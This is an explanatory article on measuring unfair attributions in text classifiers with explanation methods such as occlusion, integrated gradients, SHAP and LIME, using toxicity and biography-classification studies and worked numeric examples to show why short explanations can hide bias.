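# Using explanations to find unfair attributions in text models, and the trade-off between simple and accurate explanations

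## What an unfair attribution is, and what an accurate explanation is

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text. Websites use them to flag abusive comments, and recruiters use them to sort biographies and CVs. Many are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, which nobody can read directly, so researchers have built explanation methods for identifying what a prediction depended on. One common type of method gives each word an attribution, a number for how much the word contributed to the prediction. A high attribution for "she" or "Muslim" may be a sign that the classifier treats people unfairly. But an explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what a complex model computes, and may therefore leave out the bias.

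### Harmless sentences with high toxicity scores

An early case came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that built software for moderating online discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) described a neural network they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, where toxic meant rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Early versions of the network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

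The cause lay in the training comments, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic. If the same share of training comments was toxic, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). A network of this type can learn to use the surrounding words to judge whether a comment is an insult, but the training data had too few harmless comments containing "gay" for it to do so.

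Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to correct the balance for the worst-affected words. They tested the network on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting the names of groups into fixed toxic and harmless templates. For each name, they calculated the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the network marked as toxic, and its distance from the overall rate. The sum of these distances fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised the sum slightly, to 77.72, so the gain came from the balance of the data, not its amount.

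Later systems had the same problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Jigsaw's own Perspective API. The auditors replaced the names of minority groups with those of majority groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and platforms are moving to large language models.

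The link between "gay" and toxicity is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. A decision rule that a model learns from such a pattern is a shortcut. Definitions vary. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold when the model is in use. This definition fits "gay" well but fits gender and occupation less well, because most nurses are women and that correlation will probably hold in new data too. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) points out that refusing to reproduce such a pattern is a normative decision. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) reaches a related conclusion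 from a formal model of language: nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree, so picking out the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

A sensitive word is one that reveals or names a protected group, such as a pronoun, a first name or "Muslim". A proxy is a feature that is not protected but correlates with one that is, such as a women's college or a style of writing. An attribution is unfair when the prediction actually depends on a sensitive word or proxy and the task does not justify that dependence. If an explanation method gives "gay" a high score when the prediction did not depend on the word, the method is wrong and the score is not evidence of unfairness.

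### Using a word and using it unfairly

The most direct way to check whether a classifier uses a word is a counterfactual test, in which the tester changes only the sensitive part of a text and sees whether the prediction changes. Measuring the classifier alone cannot show whether that use is unfair, because fairness depends on the task.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes a word's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another word replaced it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a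 model has to use it, and relying on it is a mistake only if the model ignores the rest of the sentence.

A group's name is like the director's name, in that replacing "gay" with "straight" doesn't change whether a sentence is insulting. A slur is more like "not", because replacing it with a neutral word may turn abuse into an ordinary remark. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra et al., 2025), a study of hate speech classifiers, excluded texts with slurs from its data because a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity.

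Even a slur is not sufficient evidence that a post is harmful. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each annotated by at least five members of the community concerned. The annotators judged the slur to be reclaimed, meaning used to express pride or camaraderie, in about 59% of the posts. Eight language models, four of them built for moderation, agreed poorly with these judgments, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. A model's reliance on a slur can therefore be fair in one post and unfair in another.

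The harm also depends on how people use the score, as Dixon and colleagues noted. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, a bias against the word "gay" hurts people who write about being gay. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one once they approve it, the same bias gets those comments published sooner and delays everyone else's.

### Individual unfairness and group disparity

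Wang and colleagues use two kinds of measure. Individual unfairness is the size of the change in a prediction when another group takes the place of the one named in the text:

individual unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

Here f is the probability the model gives its original prediction, x is the text, and each x′ is the same text with a different group named. Suppose a model gives a comment about a Muslim neighbour an 80% probability of being toxic, and gives the versions about a Christian and a Jewish neighbour 50% and 60%. The average of those two is 55%, so the individual unfairness is 25 percentage points.

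Group disparity compares accuracy or error rates over a whole test set:

group disparity = sum over groups of | group's rate − average rate of all groups |

If a model's false positive rate is 20% for comments about one group and 10% for comments about another, the average is 15%. Each rate differs from the average by 5 points, so the disparity is 5 + 5 = 10 points.

Either measure can be zero while the other is large. Suppose a classifier ignores the names of religions but flags every comment containing "killed". Swapping the religions changes nothing, so individual unfairness is zero. But if 30 of 100 harmless comments about Muslims contain "killed", because many of them discuss attacks on mosques, and 5 of 100 about Christians do, the false positive rates are 30% and 5%, a disparity of 25 points. Suppose a second classifier gives every harmless comment a toxicity score of 0.1, or 0.4 if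 it contains "Muslim", and scores every toxic comment above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it makes no errors for any group, so the disparity is zero. But replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a harmless comment lowers its score by 0.3.

In trained models too, one measure of fairness can improve while another gets worse. Wang and colleagues tested BERT, a small language model, on comments that mentioned black or white people. When they added copies of the training texts with the groups swapped, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, but the disparity in false positive rates rose from 0.50 to 5.88. Another method of removing bias reduced the disparity in accuracy from 2.05 to zero but raised individual unfairness to 3.83. A claim that a model has become fairer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure improved.

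### Bias in Bios

Many experiments use a dataset of short biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Bias in Bios*. They searched a large archive of web pages for lines that open with a name and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and collected 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the text after that first sentence. Each person's gender is inferred from the pronouns, so the gender labels are binary, and the subjects may not have written the biographies themselves.

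De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers. The first used a record of which words each biography contains, the second used averaged word vectors, and the third was a recurrent neural network. They compared true positive rates, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. The first classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would widen the existing imbalance.

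Matton and colleagues derive how a shortcut of this kind shifts a prediction. They assume that, among people with the same label, gender has no bearing on the job-related content of the text. A classifier that has learned its training data perfectly then takes the log-odds that this content warrants, log(p / (1 − p)), and adds a constant:

λ = log(share of that gender among surgeons / share of that gender among everyone else)

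Suppose women are 14.6% of surgeons and half of everyone else. If a biography's content alone gives a 50% probability of "surgeon", taking gender into account changes that to about 63% for a man and 23% for a woman.

Bias in Bios also shows that the two fairness measures can disagree. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the pronouns and titles, between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. They then deleted these words and retrained the classifiers. A swap test on those words necessarily shows no effect, because there is nothing left to swap. The gaps between men and women shrank, but for some occupations they stayed very large. A separate network could still predict gender correctly for 68.2% of the stripped biographies, in a sample where chance was 50%. Some of the remaining information about gender came from words such as "husband"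 and "mother". Conversely, for some occupations the network gave weight to the word "women" although the gap was small or absent.

Language models also show gaps on these biographies. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1's true positive rate differed by 6.05 percentage points between men and women. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that models identify an occupation more reliably when the first name fits the occupation's gender stereotype.

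### Faithfulness, plausibility and simplicity

The word "accurate" is ambiguous when applied to explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that authors often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Faithfulness is the kind of accuracy that matters for finding bias.

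Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents how the model works, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting does not show how the model reached its answer.

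Faithfulness can be treated as a matter of degree, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. How much it loses depends partly on its simplicity, meaning how little a reader must take in, measured in words, rules, features or bits. If a prediction depends on forty words and the explanation lists only the top five, it leaves out a pronoun ranked tenth. The list may be correct about all five words and still hide an unfair attribution. Simplicity is also distinct from plausibility, since a list of three punctuation marks is simple but unconvincing.

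The trade-off between simple and faithful explanations is easy to confuse with the claim that simple models predict less accurately than complex ones. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, measured both faithfulness and predictive accuracy on one system. They trained simple linear models to imitate the output of a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes. This is a post-hoc explanation, which researchers compute after a model is trained, rather than a model designed to be readable itself. The imitation's faithfulness, measured against the network's own predictions, was 0.980 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its predictive accuracy, measured against the correct codes, was 0.901, compared with 0.906 for the network. An imitation could score well on predictive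 accuracy while relying on quite different words from the network.

### From one explanation to a systematic bias

Most explanation methods for text are local, meaning that they explain one prediction, while a global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all inputs. Suppose a faithful local explanation shows that "gay" raised the toxicity score of a harmless comment. This establishes an unfair attribution in that comment, but Balkır and colleagues give several reasons why it does not establish a systematic bias. People usually choose a comment to examine because they already suspect a bias, so the method is of little help in finding biases that nobody has thought of. The explanation also doesn't show how many other comments are affected. Balkır and colleagues found only a handful of studies that used explanation methods to investigate social bias, and nearly all of them showed a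 few examples as a demonstration.

Readers can also miss a bias that an explanation shows. For example, a classifier may be unfair to speakers of African American English mainly because it flags reclaimed slurs. If the explanation highlights the slur, anyone who does not know about the reclaimed use will see it as a good reason to flag the text.

Balkır and colleagues also see a mismatch between what explanations and fairness measures assess. Explanations concern procedural fairness, or whether the model reached its output in an acceptable way, while nearly all fairness measures, including the two above, concern outcomes. A model can give no weight to pronouns in its procedure and still produce a large gap in outcomes, as the stripped biographies show.

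One remedy is to collect many local explanations and count how often each cause of error appears. *Lost in Moderation* sampled 928 harmless texts that the services had wrongly flagged, and used attributions to judge the cause of each error. It put 27% of the sampled errors by Microsoft's service, and 6% of those by Perspective, down to a group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence. These are shares of each service's errors, so they don't show how often the services flag neutral comments that name a group.

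## How explanation methods score the words of a text

An auditor has to choose an attribution method, and the choice can reverse the finding. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues applied four common methods to the same film review and BERT classifier. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on people's names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

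The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a toxicity model scores a short comment 0.05 when it contains neither "gay" nor "stupid", 0.35 with "gay" alone, 0.60 with "stupid" alone and 0.70 with both. There are several reasonable ways to calculate how much of the 0.70 comes from "gay", and they give different numbers.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one word, runs the model again and records the change. With f(x) for the model's output on text x:

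occlusion score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

In the comment with both words, "gay" scores 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 and "stupid" scores 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. Each number is how much the toxicity score would fall if the writer deleted only that word. A negative number means the word was lowering the toxicity score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, also used the method for error analysis. Where erasing something improved the model's decision, they concluded that the model had been giving it too much weight.

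Removing each word in turn from a text of n words takes n + 1 model runs. The user also has to choose how to remove a word. Deleting it can leave a broken sentence, so many people replace it with a mask token, a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during their initial training. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that this only partly solves the problem. Developers later fine-tune the model on ordinary sentences, so a sentence with a mask token is unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. The prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the removed word did not matter.

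Occlusion also misses words that duplicate each other's effect. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to any comment containing "Muslim" or "mosque" and 0.1 to the rest. In a comment with both words, removing either one leaves the score at 0.8. Occlusion therefore assigns zero to each word, although removing both would lower the score by 0.7.

### Gradient norm and gradient times input

A neural network represents each token (a word or part of a word) as an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The gradient for a token is a list of the same length, giving the rate at which the output changes as each of those numbers increases slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the gradients for every token.

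To score a token, the user has to reduce its gradient, a list of numbers, to a single number. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. For a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), the L1 norm is 0.7 and the L2 norm is 0.5. The mean is −0.05, because the positive and negative entries nearly cancel. A large norm means that a slight change in the token's embedding would change the prediction a lot. Norms are never negative, so they don't show whether "gay" raised or lowered the toxicity score.

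Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the products:

score of token i = gradient for token i · embedding of token i

If the embedding is (2, 1), the score is 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. This estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes at a constant rate along the way. The estimate is exact for a linear model. The score can be positive or negative.

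The user also chooses between the gradient of the probability and that of the logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. In a classifier with two labels, the probability's gradient equals the logit's gradient times p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This factor is the same for every word in a text, so the choice doesn't affect how the words rank. But the factor varies between texts, from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. With the probability's gradient, all the words in a text can therefore get tiny scores when p is close to 0 or 1.

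*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an extreme example of gradients missing an input's effect. Its network has a single input, x, and outputs x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is higher. Raising x from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, and x is responsible for the whole increase. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so both the gradient and gradient times input are zero there.

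The two-word example needs one more assumption before it has gradients, because a word is either in a comment or not. Let a and b be the degrees to which "gay" and "stupid" are present, from 0 to 1, and let the model compute

f(a, b) = 0.05 + 0.30a + 0.55b − 0.20ab

This reproduces all four scores. With both words fully present, the gradient is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 for "gay" and 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 for "stupid". Gradient times input matches occlusion here only because the formula is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. Real networks are not linear in this way, so the two methods give different values for them.

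### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the actual text. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. With xᵢ for one number in the text's embeddings and bᵢ for the matching number in the baseline:

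score of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)

A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. In the one-variable network, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in output. In the two-word example, the path scales both words up from zero together. The gradient for "gay" falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.10 and averages 0.20, and the gradient for "stupid" averages 0.45.

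These two scores add up to 0.65, the difference between 0.70 and 0.05. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always sum to f(x) − f(b). Each score is thus a share of the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline, which makes the baseline the most important choice. For text, they recommend embeddings of all zeros, although no sentence has such embeddings. Other users choose the mask token, the padding token or the token for unknown words. A score of 0.20 for "gay" is therefore relative to the baseline the user picked.

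In practice, a program approximates the scores by computing the gradient at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5% of the exact value, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the expected total. In one of their tests, a network sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, and the scores showed that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

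With integrated gradients, unlike plain gradients, the choice between probability and logit can change the ranking of words. The factor p(1 − p) varies along the path, so the probability version gives most weight to the part of the path where the model is undecided. Bastings and colleagues found that this choice made a large difference for integrated gradients but little difference for the other gradient methods.

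### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For text, the members are words. Add the words to an empty comment one at a time, record how much each raises the score when it arrives, and average over every possible order. As a formula, with v(S) for the model's score when only the words in the set S are present:

Shapley value of i = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

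The factorials count the orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i. Two words have only two orders:

| Order | "gay" adds | "stupid" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "gay" first | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 |
| "stupid" first | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Occlusion gave 0.10 and 0.35. Both sets of numbers are correct. The words overlap, meaning that each adds less when the other is already there. The overlap is 0.30 + 0.55 − 0.65 = 0.20. Occlusion leaves it out of both scores, because the remaining word still produces that part of the effect when the other is deleted, so the scores sum to only 0.45. Shapley values split the overlap equally, 0.10 to each word, and sum to 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The occlusion score is what a writer needs to know whether deleting "gay" would get the comment published, while Shapley values suit someone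 who wants to account for the whole 0.65.

In a comment without "stupid", the word "gay" raises the score by 0.30. This is the effect that matters most for people who write harmless comments about being gay. An auditor who looked only at the insulting comment would find a smaller effect with either method.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular for explaining models under the name SHAP. They considered explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

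- The scores and the starting value sum to the model's output.
- A feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its score does not fall.

The proof takes the scores v(S) as given, but most models cannot run on a text with words missing, so an explanation method has to define v(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the words in S, and they often assume that features occur independently to make the calculation practical. This assumption matters a great deal for proxies. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for comments containing "mosque" and 0.1 for all others, ignoring "Muslim", and that "mosque" appears in 10% of all comments but in 50% of those with "Muslim". The expected output is 0.18 when no words are known, 0.50 given "Muslim" and 0.90 given "mosque". In a comment with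 both words, adding "Muslim" raises the expected output by 0.32 if "mosque" is not yet known and by 0 if it is. "Muslim" therefore gets the average, 0.16, although the model never uses it. Under independence, it gets zero and "mosque" gets the full 0.72.

The exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the words, or 2ⁿ times for a text of n words. That is about a million runs for 20 words and a billion for 30, so programs estimate the values from a sample of the subsets.

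Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores in the two-word example, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input. Both sets of scores add up to the output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective.

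### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one text with a linear formula:

imitated score = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d

Here d is the number of distinct words, and each z is 1 if a version of the text keeps its word and 0 if not. A word's coefficient β is its attribution. LIME usually also limits how many words get a coefficient, so that people can read the result.

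Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software finds the coefficients. It draws a random number s between 1 and d, deletes s randomly chosen words wherever they occur, and runs the model on what remains. By default it does this 5,000 times. Each version gets a weight that depends only on the share of words deleted:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν² )

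The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default, which gives a weight of 0.98 to a version that lost 10% of its words, 0.50 to one that lost half, and 0.02 to one that lost 90%. Finally, the software picks the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the imitated scores and the model's scores.

In the two-word example, the weights matter a lot because no linear formula fits all four scores. If all four versions count equally, the best fit gives "gay" 0.20 and "stupid" 0.45. If the version with neither word has almost no weight, the formula fits the other three exactly and gives 0.10 and 0.35, the same as occlusion. If the sample leaves out the original comment, as in the scheme that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, the fit gives 0.30 and 0.55, the effect of each word on its own. The formula then predicts 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.90 for the original comment, although the model's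 score is 0.70.

With longer texts and a large bandwidth, LIME gives each word a coefficient roughly proportional to the model's average score on versions of the text that keep the word, minus the mean of that average over all the words. The coefficient therefore measures how much higher the model scores versions that keep this word than versions that keep a typical word. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME behaves sensibly on simple models. For example, if a model only checks for one word, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0.

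They also found that the choice of bandwidth can reverse a conclusion. In one review, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. The user must also decide how many versions to sample and whether to delete words or mask them. Because the versions are random, a second run on the same text gives slightly different scores.

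Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of fit produces Shapley values if the weights are right. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives a version that keeps k of n words the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]

The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = n, so the formula has to match the model exactly on the empty text and the full one. In the two-word example, this fixes β₀ at 0.05 and the sum of the two words' coefficients at 0.65. Matching the single-word versions exactly would require coefficients of 0.30 and 0.55, whose sum is 0.20 too high. The two versions have equal weight, so the best fit subtracts 0.10 from each coefficient, which gives the Shapley values 0.20 and 0.45.

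### Attention weights

Many language models compute attention weights, which resemble attributions and can be read from a single model run. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and most current language models, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens, with weights that sum to 1. A model has many heads in several layers, so the user has to decide how to combine their weights, for instance by taking the mean or the maximum.

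Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain predictions since Jain and Wallace (2019) published *Attention is not Explanation*. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving each word out, and found only weak correlations. They then searched for very different weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged, and found them. If two contradictory sets of weights go with the same prediction, it is hard to call either one the reason for it.

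Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second test. Jain and Wallace had altered a finished model's attention weights separately for each text, which does not show that a model trained in the normal way would ever use such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to use different weights. They argued that attention can be one of several explanations.

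*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for a one-layer transformer. In each head, a token's contribution to the output is its attention weight times a second number, which depends on the token's content and the model's final layer. If the second number is zero, the token has no effect, however much attention it gets. If it is negative, the token lowers the output, but its attention weight is still positive. Gradients and LIME take the second number into account. The formulas cover only one layer, but deeper models process the information further after each attention step, so their attention weights leave out more of the computation.

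### Computing time

Wang and colleagues timed most of these methods on 200 comments, using BERT and Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters.

| Method | Model runs for n words | Seconds per comment, BERT | Seconds per comment, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| Gradient norm | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.026 | 0.237 |
| Gradient times input | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.025 | 0.236 |
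| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass | 0.064 | 1.784 |
| Kernel SHAP | set by the user (2ⁿ for exact values) | 0.138 | 1.374 |
| Occlusion | n + 1 | 0.330 | 4.204 |

Integrated gradients also needed about 102 GB of memory on Qwen3-4B, compared with 20 GB for a plain gradient. Kernel SHAP was faster than occlusion, which suggests that it sampled fewer versions of a comment than the comment had tokens. If so, its scores were rough estimates of the Shapley values. The timings did not include LIME, but its default of 5,000 runs would make it far slower than occlusion on a comment of ordinary length.

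### Necessity and sufficiency

All of these methods give each word one number, and Balkır and colleagues argue that a single number mixes up two kinds of importance. A word may matter because the prediction would change without it, or because the word would produce the prediction almost anywhere. They therefore compute two scores for each word of a text that a classifier has labelled hateful:

necessity = probability that replacing the word removes the label, in similar texts that contain the word and have the label

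sufficiency = probability that inserting the word produces the label, in similar texts that have neither the word nor the label

Joshi and colleagues use the same names for probabilities about the correct label, whereas these probabilities are about the label the classifier gives. In "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not treat the word as sufficient, because most sentences that mention women are harmless.

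A word can be sufficient for a label without being necessary when something else in the text would produce the label anyway. Suppose a website flags every comment that the two-word model scores above 0.3. "Gay" alone scores 0.35, so the word is sufficient for a flag. In the comment with both words, it is not necessary, because the comment still scores 0.60 without it. A test that only removes or swaps "gay" in insulting comments would find no effect on the flag and miss that the website also flags harmless comments for containing the word.

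To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues blank out random sets of words and have a language model fill the gaps. They trained the model only on harmless texts, because otherwise it might complete a sentence about Muslims with an insult, and the classifier would then react to the insult. For necessity, the blanks include the word in question, and the score reflects how often the classifier drops the label. For sufficiency, the word stays while other words change, and the score reflects how often the classifier keeps the label. They replaced each word about 100 times on average, so the method takes a lot of computation. Users can read the altered sentences and judge whether they make sense. Balkır and colleagues found the quality of these sentences mixed.

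The study covers six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets labelled for either hate speech or abuse in general. The scores come from plainly hateful sentences about women or Muslims in HateCheck, a set of test sentences built from templates. The last column below gives the share of neutral or positive sentences about the same group that the classifier wrongly flagged.

| Training data and label | Word | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Wrongly flagged |
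|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.36 | 0.018 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

The two abuse classifiers have nearly the same SHAP score for "Muslims" but different sufficiency scores. The one with the higher sufficiency wrongly flags 78% of the harmless sentences, and the other flags 22%. This pattern doesn't hold across all six classifiers. Of the two trained on a third dataset, the one with the lower sufficiency for "women" made more errors on harmless sentences about women. Evidence from six classifiers and two groups supports using sufficiency as a warning sign for this kind of error, but it cannot show how closely sufficiency and these errors are related in general.

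### Reliance on sensitive words over many texts

To judge a model rather than one prediction, auditors have to combine scores from many texts. Wang and colleagues start from a list of sensitive words for each group. In each text they take the sensitive word whose score is furthest from zero:

reliance(x) = score of the sensitive word with the largest absolute score in x

If "Muslim" scores 0.10 and "she" scores −0.25, and both are on the list of sensitive words, the reliance is −0.25. Wang and colleagues then average the absolute values over a dataset. Without the absolute values, a model that raised the toxicity scores of half the comments by 0.3 because of a group's name, and lowered those of the other half by 0.3, would appear not to rely on the name. They also tried the sum and the mean of the sensitive words' scores, with similar results. Rescaling the scores within each text worked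 less well.

Li and colleagues had also averaged over a whole dataset, but they used relative changes. According to the survey *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), they divided the change in the correct label's negative log-probability by its original value. This exaggerates small effects on confident predictions. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as a change of about 100%, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 counts as 36%.

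The reliance score depends on the explanation method used to compute it. Gradient norms and occlusion scores are in different units, so a reliance of 0.2 from one cannot be compared with 0.2 from the other. The score leaves out proxies that are not on the word list, such as the name of a women's college. It also depends on the texts. With occlusion, the two-word model's reliance on "gay" is 0.30 in comments without "stupid" and 0.10 in comments with it. The same model therefore has an average reliance of 0.28 if 90% of the comments that mention "gay" are without "stupid", and 0.12 if only 10% are.

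## Why a short explanation must leave something out

LIME's limit on the number of words is part of how Ribeiro and colleagues defined the method. Among the formulas g that a person could read, LIME looks for the one with the smallest total of

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L is the local error, the sum of squared differences between the scores of the model f and the formula g on altered versions of the text x, weighted by πₓ. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of words in the formula or the depth of a decision tree. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for formulas with at most K words and to infinity for longer ones, so LIME looks for the most faithful formula within that limit. They suggest K could be as large as the user can handle, but leave open how to find that number.

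### A one-word explanation of a two-word decision

The toxicity model from the previous section scores a comment 0.05 with neither word, 0.35 with "gay", 0.60 with "stupid" and 0.70 with both. If all four versions count equally, these are the best formulas of each length:

| Words allowed | Best formula | Local error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.425 | 0.2525 |
| 1 | 0.20, plus 0.45 for "stupid" | 0.05 |
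| 2 | 0.10, plus 0.20 for "gay" and 0.45 for "stupid" | 0.01 |

The last 0.01 of the error comes from the overlap between the words, which no sum of separate word scores can express. The one-word formula removes 80% of the error, and adding "gay" lowers it by only 0.04 more. With any penalty between 0.04 and 0.20 per word, LIME's explanation would therefore include only "stupid".

Suppose the website removes every comment that scores above 0.65. It removes the comment with both words, which scores 0.70, and gives its writer the explanation "stupid". But without "gay" the comment would have scored 0.60, and the website would have kept it. Two people can therefore post the same insult, and the website removes only the comment that also contains "gay". The one-word formula gives both comments 0.65, so it does not distinguish between them.

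The explanation is right about "stupid", but both words were necessary for the removal, so deleting either one would have saved the comment. The scores don't show this because they divide up the 0.70, while the writer wants to know about the removal. An auditor could instead explain the decision, counting a removal as 1 and anything else as 0. Only the version with both words then gets a 1, so each word has a Shapley value of 0.5. This describes what happened better, but a one-word explanation would still leave out one of the two causes.

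A longer list doesn't always help. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation can only show what its features can represent. Their example is an image model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no selection of image patches can explain. Similarly, if a model gives CVs lower scores because of their sentence length, no list of words can show this.

Short explanations expose some shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A shortcut this strong ranks high enough to appear in a short explanation. A short explanation is more likely to leave out a word that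 has a modest score but still changes the decision, like "gay" in the two-word model.

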